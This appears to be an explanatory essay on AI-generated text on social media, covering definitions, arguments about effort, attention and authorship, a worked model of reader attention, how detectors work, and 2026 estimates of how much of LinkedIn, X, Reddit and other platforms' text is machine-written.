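# AI-generated text on social media: do readers want it, and does it harm public discussion?

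## The question and its terms

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to ask a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write fluently on request, for a post, a comment or a reply. Much of this text ends up on social media, in the same feed as other people's writing and usually without a label. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the detection company Pangram had flagged 40% of longer posts on LinkedIn, the professional network, as fully AI-generated. Some readers complain about such text and some platforms have begun to restrict it, but people keep posting it. People disagree about whether anyone wants to read it and whether it harms the discussions it appears in, partly because "AI-generated", "engagement" and "wanting to read" each have several meanings.

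### How AI text gets into a feed

The most familiar way to produce an AI-generated post is to ask a chatbot to write one or improve a rough draft, then copy the answer across. The platform receives what looks like any other post. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, looked at how people phrase these requests. They searched WildChat, a collection of nearly a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to logging in return for free access, for requests to rework an existing social media post. They found 53, a tiny number against more than half a million English-language conversations. LinkedIn was the most common destination, with 17, and people typically asked the chatbot to turn a text into a post, to change its tone, or to write in a role such as a marketer's. The researchers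 filtered strictly and left out requests to write a post from nothing, so the result is a better guide to how people phrase these requests than to how often they make them.

Many platforms build a similar service into their own sites. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policy, help and news pages of 40 popular platforms in the spring of 2025 and found that 17 offered their own generative tools, including Meta's writing assistants on Facebook. In July 2026 LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice.

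Academics have built tools of this sort too. In the experiment in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), some participants could click a button for ideas on how to start a conversation, while others could ask an AI for suggestions on a comment they had already written.

An automated account can post without a person writing each post. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can tag Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, in any thread, and Grok replies in public. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About four in five requests were replies in existing conversations, more than half sought information or a fact-check, and the answers seldom reached many people besides the person who asked. Grok posts under its own name, but other automated accounts pose as people. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief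 product officer, wrote in July 2026 that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, though that figure does not show how many get through.

Finally, the platform may add text that no user posted. Ten of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues examined used generative AI to summarise users' material, answer searches from it, or publish their own content. YouTube offers summaries of videos, and Quora, a question-and-answer site, posts machine-written answers to some of its users' questions. In June 2026, Meta announced an AI Mode for Facebook that answers searches from public posts, including those in Groups (Jungco, *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, 2026). Meta has also introduced AI summaries of the comments under Facebook posts. A writer at Social Media Today could not see why the company would want them, since people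 who read the summary may stop commenting.

### Generated or assisted, labelled or undisclosed

AI-generated text is text in which a language model produced all or almost all of the wording, as when someone types in a topic and posts the output. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote or steered and a model then edited or extended.

Joos and colleagues place AI use in writing posts on a four-stage scale. In the first stage, a person uses AI to brainstorm or outline, then writes the post alone. In the second, the model fixes grammar, smooths phrases or fits a draft to a platform without changing the content. In the third, the model adds an idea or a line that the author did not supply and may not have checked, but this still counts as assistance because most of the post is the author's. In the fourth, the model expands a bare instruction into a whole post. Readers would probably most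 want to know about the move from the second stage to the third, where the model starts adding content. A colleague's account of a product launch still rests on what the colleague saw after a model tidies it, but if the model adds a lesson the team supposedly learned, that lesson may be made up.

Only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content, and few of those definitions matched. TikTok counted anything that machine learning had generated or modified, and listed images, video and audio but not text. Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counted only work produced entirely or mostly by AI. Researchers' definitions vary too. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to AI-assisted material, and participants in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) read a definition that included posts made with AI "entirely or in part". A figure for "AI-generated content" may therefore include paragraphs lightly edited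 by AI, entirely synthetic videos, or both.

Outsiders rarely know how a post was written, so to count AI-generated posts they rely on a detector, software that estimates from the text alone how likely it is that a language model wrote it. Every detector makes mistakes. For people who write their own posts, the most important measure of these is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly marks as AI-generated. Some detectors also try to place a text on a scale from human-written to AI-generated. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used one called EditLens to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts by how heavily AI had edited them, rather than simply classifying each one as human or AI. It had to exclude posts of fewer than 50 words because they give the detector too little text to work with. The same limit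 would exclude a great many comments.

An AI label is a notice telling the reader that AI wrote or helped write a text. The author, the platform or a researcher running an experiment can add it. AI text without a label is undisclosed, though not necessarily with intent to deceive. Someone who has a chatbot tidy two sentences may not think there is anything to disclose. Most AI text on social media is probably undisclosed. Platforms that require labels mostly focus on realistic pictures, sound and video, and several recognise AI media by digital signatures that the generating software attaches to the file. Text pasted from a chatbot into a post has no file to carry a signature. One exception is Medium, a site for longer writing, which asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but not the use of a grammar checker.

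Readers may still suspect AI use when it is not disclosed, but their suspicions are unreliable. Joos and colleagues showed people LinkedIn-style posts, some of which a model had reworked, and asked whether a human had written each one without AI. Participants were right in 49% of their judgements, wrong in 38% and undecided in the rest, and they tended to assume a human author.

### Three questions that can have different answers

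Because a label and the text beneath it can vary separately, the topic breaks into three questions:

- Do people want to read text that they know a machine wrote?
- How do they respond to such text when they do not know?
- What happens to a discussion as the share of such text grows?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might turn away from a labelled post but enjoy the same words unlabelled, and this need not be a mistake if part of what they value is the effort or intention behind the words. Joos and colleagues conclude that testing the effect of a label requires showing labels, which can even go on text a person wrote, while testing the effect of the machine's wording requires showing real AI text without disclosing its source. Neither experiment can replace the other, though people often cite them as if they could.

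Public discussion can get worse even when each post is acceptable on its own, for example when forty competent comments in a thread make the same point in the same tone. People who have never used a chatbot may also behave differently when they see many such comments. They might write less because they doubt that anyone is listening, or accuse a real person of being a bot. A spillover is an effect of AI text on the reading or writing of people who did not use AI themselves. Spillovers can also be good, as when one user asks Grok about a doubtful claim and everyone else in the thread can see the reply. Experiments that show one post at a time to one reader cannot detect either kind of spillover.

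### Reading, engagement and value

Willingness to read means whether a person starts a text or keeps reading it. Researchers can ask people what they would do, time them while they read, or require them to give up money or effort to see the rest. Asking is easy but measures only intention. Timing measures behaviour, but it also counts time when a reader is confused or has put the phone down. Requiring money or effort is the strictest test, but it is the least like a social media feed, where the next post is always free.

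Engagement is the visible response to a post: reactions, comments, shares and votes. Platforms follow it closely and often define it more broadly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response to each, from replying and retweeting to lingering on it for at least two minutes.

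A response to a post is weak evidence that someone read it. People may read something closely without responding, or share it without opening it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had shared about 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them. Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere, and a link to a news site differs from a post that anyone can read in place, so the percentage does not apply to AI-written posts. But people very likely share some of those without reading them too.

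An engagement count is weak evidence that readers were glad of a post, since an angry comment adds to it just as a grateful one does. Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm picked for each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and had the users rate all of them without sorting them by source. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a sizeable difference, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers thinking worse of their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. The study covers one platform at one time, before Twitter became X, and did not examine AI authorship, but it is good evidence that a system can draw responses without giving people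 more of what they say they want.

What readers say they want is also an imperfect measure. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. Many platforms survey their users because, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) explains, behaviour alone does not fully show what a person gets out of a session. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, and respondents may describe the reader they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study in which young American adults arranged feeds for imagined users, proposes ranking by stated preference as a complement to ranking by engagement, which seems about right. Extra likes for an AI-polished post do not settle whether readers valued it, and people who say in a survey that they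 avoid AI text may still be stopping to read it.

Discussion quality means how informative, reasoned and civil a conversation is as a whole, how varied the contributions are, and how evenly people share the talking. Researchers either ask participants to rate the conversation or have human or machine coders score the comments against a list of criteria. The two methods can give different results, since a discussion may feel pleasant to participants while the comments grow more alike. The number of comments is not a reliable measure of quality, because a button that suggests an opening line will tend to produce more comments whether or not the conversation improves.

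### Slop, dead-Internet talk and covert campaigns

Critics call the worst of this material AI slop, a pejorative for AI-made content, usually produced in bulk, that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces "slop" from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s and then to rubbish in general. Internet users began applying it to AI output around 2022, in reaction to the first popular image generators, and the British programmer Simon Willison helped to popularize it in 2024. Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year for 2025, and so did The Economist, as Axios noted in *"Slop" to the top* (2025). Merriam-Webster's editors remarked of the year's flood of slop that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up", which again describes the gap between stated and revealed preference.

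"Slop" is a judgement of quality, so it makes a poor unit of measurement. A careful AI-assisted post need not be slop, and people wrote plenty of empty posts before 2022. Many of the best-known examples of slop are pictures and videos rather than text. When LinkedIn added a button marked "Seems like AI slop", Srinivasan conceded that slop "is hard to define and the definition changes". Over a million people had clicked the button by late August 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Readers are bad at spotting AI text, so those clicks are better evidence that posts irritated people than that AI wrote them.

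People who complain about slop often mention the dead Internet theory. The original version, which spread from online forums in 2021, was a conspiracy theory that bots produce most of what is online and that governments or companies arranged this to manipulate the public. Most people who invoke it now mean only that machines seem to be crowding out people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory very seriously but was now seeing a lot of Twitter accounts that seemed to be run by language models.

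Covert influence campaigns, in which a government or political group uses false accounts to promote a message while hiding its role, are a separate problem. They deceive readers about who is speaking and why, and would do so even if paid staff typed every word. The usual remedy is to find the network of accounts and remove it. An ordinary user who posts a chatbot's paragraph under their own name conceals, at most, where the wording came from. People confuse the two in public argument partly because both use the same tools and can produce posts that look the same. People who post in bulk for advertising money or followers fall between the two, but they belong with ordinary users for questions about how AI text affects a feed, since they mostly want attention and have no hidden sponsor.

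There are several kinds of evidence. Critics and philosophers argue about whether readers should care who or what wrote a text. Researchers use detectors to count AI-generated texts, survey people about them, show people texts with and without labels, and put small groups into online discussions where some members have an AI tool. Others study how people actually post on LinkedIn or Reddit, though those who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. Journalists and moderators report single cases, which can show that something happens but not how often.

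## Arguments about why authorship matters

People who object to AI-generated posts usually say that the author made no effort, that the posts make good ones harder to find, or that nobody is really speaking. Defenders answer that readers should judge posts by their content and that AI writing help lets more people take part. These arguments lead to different predictions about when readers will mind, so experiments can partly settle which of them matter.

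### Effort and "ai;dr"

Before language models, a long and tidy post took time to write, so readers could take it as a sign that the author cared about the subject, even before judging its content. Economists call such evidence a signal, and it is informative only if it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality in question than for people who have it. Writing eight coherent paragraphs on a town's bus cuts used to be much harder for someone with nothing to say about buses. With a chatbot, it takes almost no effort for anyone, so readers can no longer tell from the eight paragraphs which kind of author posted them.

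In February 2026 the complaint acquired a slogan, "ai;dr". The consultant Leon Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces it to a long public letter in which Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The developer David Minnigerode, with only its style to go on, replied on Threads that the letter was "tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", but "also kinda ai;dr". O'Toole (2026), in *Initialism*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, records that the joke spread to Bluesky on 11 February, where one user urged everyone to adopt it and another thought it would crash LinkedIn.

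Two days after Minnigerode's reply, a blog post called "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In it, a pseudonymous developer asked, "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?" A Mastodon user had proposed the same abbreviation as a joke in September 2024. Furze suggests that it took eighteen months to catch on because a shorthand for refusing to read suspected AI text is useful only once people suspect it everywhere. The irritation lasted into August 2026, when a second post with the same title, by Rick Manelius, spread on Hacker News. In *Have Your Claude Call My Claude*, the blogger Matt Blodgett (2026) admitted to "a sudden rush of indignation" when handed pasted chatbot output to read.

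Furze notes that "tl;dr" is a judgement about how much effort a text takes to read, while "ai;dr" is a judgement about where it came from. One popular definition of slop combines the two. Willison (2026) quoted a Bluesky user who applied the word to anything that takes more effort to consume than it took to make. This definition only works if it compares the author's effort with a single reader's, because ten thousand readers together will always spend more effort on a post than its author did, however hard the author worked.

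If readers treat effort as a signal, an AI label should put them off even when the wording stays the same. The effect should be weaker when they learn that the author worked hard on the draft, and stronger when the message is meant to show care, as with condolences. Experimenters can test these predictions by varying what they tell readers.

Budd (2026) gives the best reply to the argument that a text is not worth reading if its author did not bother to write it. Barack Obama did not write most of his speeches. He supplied the argument, structure and tone, his speechwriter Ben Rhodes wrote a draft, and Obama reworked it until it sounded like him. Few people would say that this made the speeches not worth hearing. The comparison is a good defence of AI-assisted text whose author supplied the ideas, but a much weaker defence of a post that a model expanded from one line. Even for assisted text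 it is imperfect, because Rhodes put effort into the drafts and audiences know that presidents employ speechwriters.

Effort does not make a text good. The Seth's Blog post *AI slop* (2026) describes a 400-page science fiction novel that was overwrought and banal within two pages, though its author boasted of having used no AI. In *What is AI slop?*, Furze (2026) prefers a definition of slop based on effort to the dictionary's. The novel would not count as slop under that definition, since writing it surely took longer than reading it. Still, effort can be a useful signal for a reader deciding what to open, who needs only a rough correlation between effort and quality.

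A more damaging objection to the slogan "ai;dr" is that readers cannot see how much effort went into a text. Furze imagines an author who feeds a model their own notes, dictates rough sections, throws away most of the suggestions and rewrites the rest. Readers see none of that work. Furze compares this author to the people in a 1990s experiment by Elizabeth Newton who tapped out well-known tunes for listeners to identify. The tappers expected the listeners to be right half the time, but the listeners were right only 3 times out of 120. A reader who applies "ai;dr" to anything that sounds like a chatbot therefore dismisses careful and careless authors alike, along with people who write that way without AI.

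A careless author can also hide their use of AI. *Humanizer*, an add-on for AI agents, removes the features that Wikipedia's editors list as signs of AI writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how people identify such writing, reports that Humanizer had more than 63,400 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub by early November 2026. If making text look human becomes as easy as making it look polished, readers will be able to infer little about an author's effort from either quality.

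### Attention and the cost of sorting

People who don't care how much effort went into a post may still object that easily produced text wastes readers' time. The author saves an hour, but every reader spends a minute discovering that the post has no substance. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a literature review, reports that the writer Cory Doctorow calls this "nonconsensual slopping", in which someone sends strangers unchecked output to try to get them to check it for free.

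Programmers know the problem well, because open-source projects accept contributions from anyone and volunteers have to review them. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) draws on 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts from discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One reviewer complained that contributors were "literally just using you to do their job". The paper compares the contributors to the herders in Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, who each gain by adding an animal to a shared pasture while overgrazing harms them all. Even accurate AI-assisted reports can burden reviewers when they run to hundreds of repetitive lines. Moderators and Facebook group administrators resemble these reviewers more than ordinary users do, since ordinary users don't have to check every post and can scroll past.

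The damage could go further through what economists call adverse selection. In George Akerlof's standard example, used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average car for sale gets worse. Similarly, readers of a feed who cannot tell careful posts from empty ones will give every post the attention an average one deserves. Careful writers then get less attention than they have earned, and some will stop writing.

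The LessWrong essay *in defense of slop* replies that people make things when the value exceeds the cost of making them, so when the cost falls, they also make things of lower value. Average quality can therefore drop while the number of good posts rises, and the essay considers slop a by-product of a change that is good overall. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* adds that every media revolution flooded its market with rubbish and that audiences adapted. Printing brought cheap chapbooks and, in the 1700s, the hack writers of London's Grub Street. MINT Research answers that Grub Street still had to pay for paper, typesetting and distribution, which limited its output, while one more AI post costs almost nothing.

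### A worked model

A small model with invented numbers shows how readers could end up abandoning a feed that still contains good writing. Suppose that reading a post costs a reader 2 units of time and attention, that a good post is worth 10 and that a bad one is worth nothing. Human posts are good 30% of the time, so the average human post is worth 3, and reading it leaves a gain of 1. AI posts are good 10% of the time, so the average AI post is worth 1, and reading it leaves a loss of 1. If a share *s* of the feed is AI-generated and the reader cannot tell which posts those are, the average post is worth

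3(1 − *s*) + 1*s* = 3 − 2*s*.

Suppose 30% of human posts and 10% of AI posts are good, a good post is worth 10 units to the reader, other posts are worth nothing, and reading any post takes 2 units of effort. If AI writes a share *s* of the posts and readers can't tell which ones, the average post is worth 3 − 2*s* units, so reading is worthwhile only while *s* is below 0.5. For example, if AI wrote 60 of 100 posts, 12 human posts and 6 AI posts would be good. Together they would be worth 180 units, but reading all 100 posts would take 200 units of effort. Readers would do best to stop reading altogether, and human authors would lose their audience even though they write as well as before.

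Accurate labels keep readers from giving up on the human posts. When 60 of every 100 posts are AI-generated, a reader who skips those and reads the other 40 comes out 40 ahead. The labels need not be complete. If half the AI posts are labelled, the reader faces 70 unlabelled posts, 40 of them by people, and still comes out 10 ahead. Labels also help when AI's share is low enough that reading everything is worthwhile. At a 40% share, reading everything yields a gain of 20 per hundred posts, and reading only the human ones yields 60.

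All this assumes that AI posts are much worse than human ones. If 25% of AI posts are good, each is worth 2.5 on average, which is more than the effort of reading it, so the reader keeps reading even when the feed has no human posts left. This holds whenever more than 20% of AI posts are good, a threshold equal to the effort of reading a post divided by the value of a good one.

| Chance that an AI post is good | Average value of an AI post | AI share above which the reader stops |
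|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 33% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 20% or more | 2 or more | never |

If AI-generated posts are good enough to be worth reading, a label doesn't help a reader whose only concern is not wasting attention, and a reader who skipped all labelled posts would miss good ones. So the attention argument depends on the quality of AI-generated text, which could change from one year's models to the next.

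The model leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it too pessimistic. In the model, a reader has to read a whole post to find out whether it is any good. Suppose instead that the reader can recognize a bad post at a glance and lose only 0.5. An AI post then yields a gain of 8 one time in ten and a loss of 0.5 the other nine, for an average gain of 0.35, so the reader never leaves. A glance helps less when bad posts look good. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists "superficial competence" among the typical features of slop, meaning a polish that would take real skill without AI and that hides a lack of substance. A feed full of such posts would be much closer to the model than a feed full of obvious junk.

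Real readers also follow people whose earlier posts they liked and learn which accounts to skip, rather than drawing posts at random, so a known author can keep an audience in a feed that is mostly AI text. Newcomers with no record would suffer most. A good ranking algorithm could hide bad posts whoever wrote them, but one that rewards reactions could promote bad posts if AI posts are good at drawing reactions. The model also assumes a fixed set of writers. If human authors leave as their readers do, or if AI tools bring in people who would never have posted, the share *s* changes.

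In another model, people keep reading but end up knowing less. Andrew Peterson's 2025 simulation, summarised by MINT Research, assumes that language models produce mostly common views and seldom rare ones. When AI content is 20% cheaper to use than other sources, the simulated society's beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth. The reviewers note that nobody has yet tied assumptions such as the 20% discount to data.

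### Who is speaking

Suppose a neighbour posts that the new clinic in town treated her well. Readers learn something about the clinic, and they also have someone to ask about it and someone to blame if the story is false. Philosophers disagree about what gives readers a reason to believe her. On the assurance view of testimony, the reason is that she invites readers to trust her and takes responsibility for her claim being true. A rival view treats testimony as ordinary evidence, as good as the speaker's record of being right. People who hold the rival view should be content with AI text once models are reliable enough, but those who hold the assurance view would still object to it however much the models improved.

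Drawing on the philosopher David Enoch's work on how people give each other reasons, MINT Research argues that AI-generated text often looks like testimony and invites belief as testimony does, but no one intends to communicate anything by it and no one is accountable if it is wrong. The Oxford scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues have a related worry about what they call "careless speech", whose harm they expect to build up slowly as information becomes more uniform and errors get into shared records. In Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, Wachter said that companies train models to be engaging, human-sounding and profitable, and that whether the output is true is not a concern. That is too strong, since developers do train models to be accurate. False statements become less of a worry as models improve, but the lack of accountability remains.

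One reply is that a person can answer for a text without having written it. Someone who reads a chatbot's paragraph, agrees with it and posts it under their own name is telling readers that they endorse it, as a signatory to an open letter does. Seth's Blog replaces the question of who made a text with the question of who approved it. The philosopher Brian Earp (2026) tried this approach in *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, an essay mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Earp disclosed this at the top and explained that the byline meant something like editorship, or "schmauthorship".

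This reply answers the communication argument when someone has checked the text and means it. It fails for automated accounts that pose as people, and for a LinkedIn post with an invented lesson whose author never read the draft closely. Meaning what a message says is also separate from putting effort into it. A person who types "so sorry, thinking of you" in three seconds means it, while a marketer may spend a day tuning prompts to produce a moving story, presented as true, about an employee who does not exist.

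If communication is what readers care about, they should object most to AI text in the first person, such as memories, opinions and apologies, and least to recipes or summaries they can check. They should also object less when a named person vouches for the text. The effort argument does not predict this, since vouching takes little time.

### Judging the words, and who gets to write them

The simplest argument for AI text is that a true, useful or funny post is no worse because a machine wrote it. Experts interviewed for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) agreed that people write slop too, such as excessive marketing copy and rambling prose. One said the term best fits the "brazen publishing" of material that wastes a reader's time. The critic Francesco D'Isa, cited by MINT Research, argues that most culture was always mediocre and that holding machines to a stricter standard reflects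 cultural anxiety. The Algorithmic Bridge's *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, by someone who writes about AI for a living, starts from a similar premise but defends "ai;dr" as a quality filter, because human writing that could pass for a chatbot's probably doesn't deserve the reader's time either.

Judging posts by content alone is difficult in practice because, as the worked model shows, readers must decide whether to start a post before they have read enough to judge it. At that point, authorship is evidence about what the content is likely to be. A reader who believes in judging words alone can therefore sensibly use an AI label to decide what to open, provided that AI posts really are worse on average. If they stop being worse, that reader should stop using the label this way. Someone who still avoids labelled posts then must care about effort or communication, or be prejudiced.

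Many people read social media but seldom post, some because they write slowly, fear ridicule or are working in a second language. According to the participation argument, a model that turns their rough notes into clear English could bring their knowledge into discussions that fluent writers would otherwise dominate. If so, platforms with writing tools should see more people posting, with the largest increase among those who used to post least. Readers who don't know how the posts were written should find them at least as useful as earlier posts. The argument fits an immigrant nurse who has a chatbot correct a comment on hospital staffing much better than it fits a marketer who produces thirty posts a week, although a detector may flag both texts as AI-generated.

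The best reply is that AI does help people join discussions, but they may need only a little of it. Correcting grammar or translating a draft removes most of the language barrier without changing the ideas, so this benefit is a much better argument for AI-assisted text than for AI-generated text. With heavier help, contributions may become more alike, so that more people take part but add few new views. And if readers lose interest in anything that sounds like AI, the people who most need the help will lose their audience by using it.

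The suspicion also falls on people who used no AI. Furze cites Guardian reporting that workers trained in Nigerian business English helped shape early models' vocabulary by rating their output, so that some people's ordinary formal English now sounds artificial to readers elsewhere. Older detectors made matters worse. *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) cites average false positive rates above 60% for non-native writers of English. Newer tools appear to be far better. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, reports that in large audits of Pangram's detector, the rate for non-native writers was indistinguishable from the very low overall rate. That removes much of the case against the best detectors, but most accusations come from readers going by instinct. *Contextuality and Contradictions* found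 that people who call a text AI-generated often rely on context rather than any agreed set of features, and that the accusations put writers under intense pressure to avoid sounding like AI.

### Slop as a social judgement

If people disagree about which texts are slop, the word may describe a relation between a text and its audience. So and colleagues took this position in the title of a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *AI 'slop' is a social judgement*. So and Long similarly argue that the value or harm of an AI-made text or image comes from who makes it, who engages with it and why, and cannot be judged from the text or image alone. In their view, the real problem is that the signals people once used to judge quality no longer work, so tools that filter out AI content as if it were pollution address the wrong problem.

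Ordinary users seem to apply the word "slop" as a social judgement. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, amplified, contested*, analysed 516 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to slop. Users complained of defects and of algorithms that pushed the material at them, but some also enjoyed it, and Li and Banks conclude that slop is something audiences contest rather than a fixed category. These users may not be typical, because such communities attract people with strong feelings about slop. A social judgement is also not necessarily arbitrary, and readers who call a post empty may be right.

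Kommers and colleagues go further and defend some slop. They argue that it keeps spreading because people want more content than humans can supply. Everyone, they say, would enjoy some things that nobody makes because the audience is too small to justify the work. Their main example is a video of a child's own father dancing in his underwear, which would delight the child and bore everyone else. They also point out that critics have often dismissed "low" culture and regretted it later. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, and Rockwell now has his own museum. Their case rests more on pictures and video than on written posts. The nearest equivalent in a social media feed might be an explanation of an obscure dispute that no person would bother to write for one confused reader.

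In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the example does not fit Kommers and colleagues' own definition of slop. That definition rests partly on mass production and a lack of communicative intent, but the child makes the video for private enjoyment and with a specific joke in mind. They add that kitsch won respect because people shared it and argued about it over many years, which is not possible with personalised content made for one person. Critics also dismissed spam and clickbait, and neither has won respect since. The objection about fit is convincing, and it leaves Kommers and colleagues with a good defence of personalised AI content but a much weaker one of the mass-produced posts that people complain about.

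Kommers and colleagues start from what people want, but Nishal and colleagues answer that platforms design their services to create a constant appetite for content, and that satisfying it is not a social benefit. They offer no measurements, but Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them gives the objection some support. Nishal and colleagues also object that considering only how little it takes to type a prompt ignores the burden on others, including the energy used, the human work crowded out, and the effect on the father, who was not asked.

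## How much social media text is machine-written

The worked model in the last section depends on the share of a feed that AI writes. Two companies estimated that share in 2026 at 14% and 18%, for different sets of platforms. Both sell the detectors they used, and both counted only text their own customers saw. The reliability of their estimates depends on how the detectors work and how often they are wrong.

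### How a detector works

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it mostly picks words it rates as likely. One way to recognise its text is therefore to run a passage through a language model and measure how predictable each word was. Researchers call the average unpredictability "perplexity". People choose less predictable words than models do, and some of their sentences are much less predictable than others, a variation researchers call "burstiness". GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, relies on both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026. People also write predictable prose, especially in posts announcing a new job, so this method can mistake their writing for a model's.

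The other way is to collect many texts by people and by models and train a program, called a classifier, to tell them apart. The classifier learns its own patterns from these examples instead of using a list of telltale words. Pangram's detector works this way, and its developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on those.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, tested 14 detectors on the same collection of texts. Eight of them used an older model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable each text was, and classified between 62% and 73% of the texts correctly. A classifier that the researchers trained on the output of 12 newer models got 98% right. Another, trained by others on GPT-2's output, got only 62% right, so classifiers need new examples whenever people start using new models.

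Both kinds of detector need a fairly long text, because each word is only weak evidence. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair coin after 20 tosses, but after 1,000 it will usually have landed heads about 550 times, which a fair coin almost never does. Em dashes, for example, appeared about 11 times per 10,000 words on recent web pages in early 2026, twice the rate of three years earlier, according to the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, only about one in 22 comments of 40 words would contain an em dash. Detectors use subtler patterns than punctuation, but a 40-word comment contains few of those either.

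A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-generated if the score is above a chosen threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for the detector Originality.ai reduced the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 0.27% to 0.11%, but increased the share of Claude Opus 4 texts missed from 30% to 42%. A school that might expel a student should choose a high threshold and accept that it will miss some cheating. Someone who only wants to count AI-generated posts can tolerate more errors of both kinds, as long as they know the error rates and correct for them.

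### The counts for 2026

In April 2026, Pangram released a browser extension that checks posts for AI-generated text as the user scrolls. The company asked users to share the results and by July had collected 1,002,627 different posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. The trade site PPC Land reported that Pangram's detector classified 13.8% of them as fully AI-generated, and 25.7% of those over 250 words.

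*Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026), published in December, reports figures from GPTZero's extension, which had scanned 43 million posts on nine social media, writing and review platforms since February. Of the posts it scanned from July to October on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit, the extension flagged 18% as AI and another 3% as a mixture. For posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, or very roughly 170 to 350 words, the figure was 38%.

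The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives Pangram's results by platform and length, which can stand beside GPTZero's:

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
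| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

The companies rank the platforms in the same order. Their LinkedIn figures, 41% and 42%, are less comparable than they look, because Pangram's covers only long posts and GPTZero's covers the whole platform. Pangram's figure for shorter LinkedIn posts is 30%.

An overall figure such as 13.8% depends as much on where Pangram's users spend their time as on how much social media text is machine-written. Reddit supplied 37% of the posts and LinkedIn about a third, so the average would have been higher if the users had read less Reddit. Pangram also counted each post once, however many of its users saw it, so the figures are shares of the different posts that users came across rather than shares of views.

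Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argued in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are a lower bound, since people who install a detector are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text, which would make the figures too high for everyone else. Nobody knows which effect is larger. GPTZero's users are also self-selected, because its tool scans only for people who install the extension and log in.

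A third vendor, Originality.ai, reports a figure about twice as high. Its *LinkedIn AI Content Study* classified 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". The company chose posts of at least 100 words on nine topics rather than sampling people's feeds. Its January figure was 53.7%, but that covered posts by 99 influential people, so the difference is not evidence that AI use jumped in six months. "Likely AI" is also a looser category than Pangram's "fully AI-generated". In the January study it meant any score of 0.5 or more.

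### Earlier counts and the rest of the web

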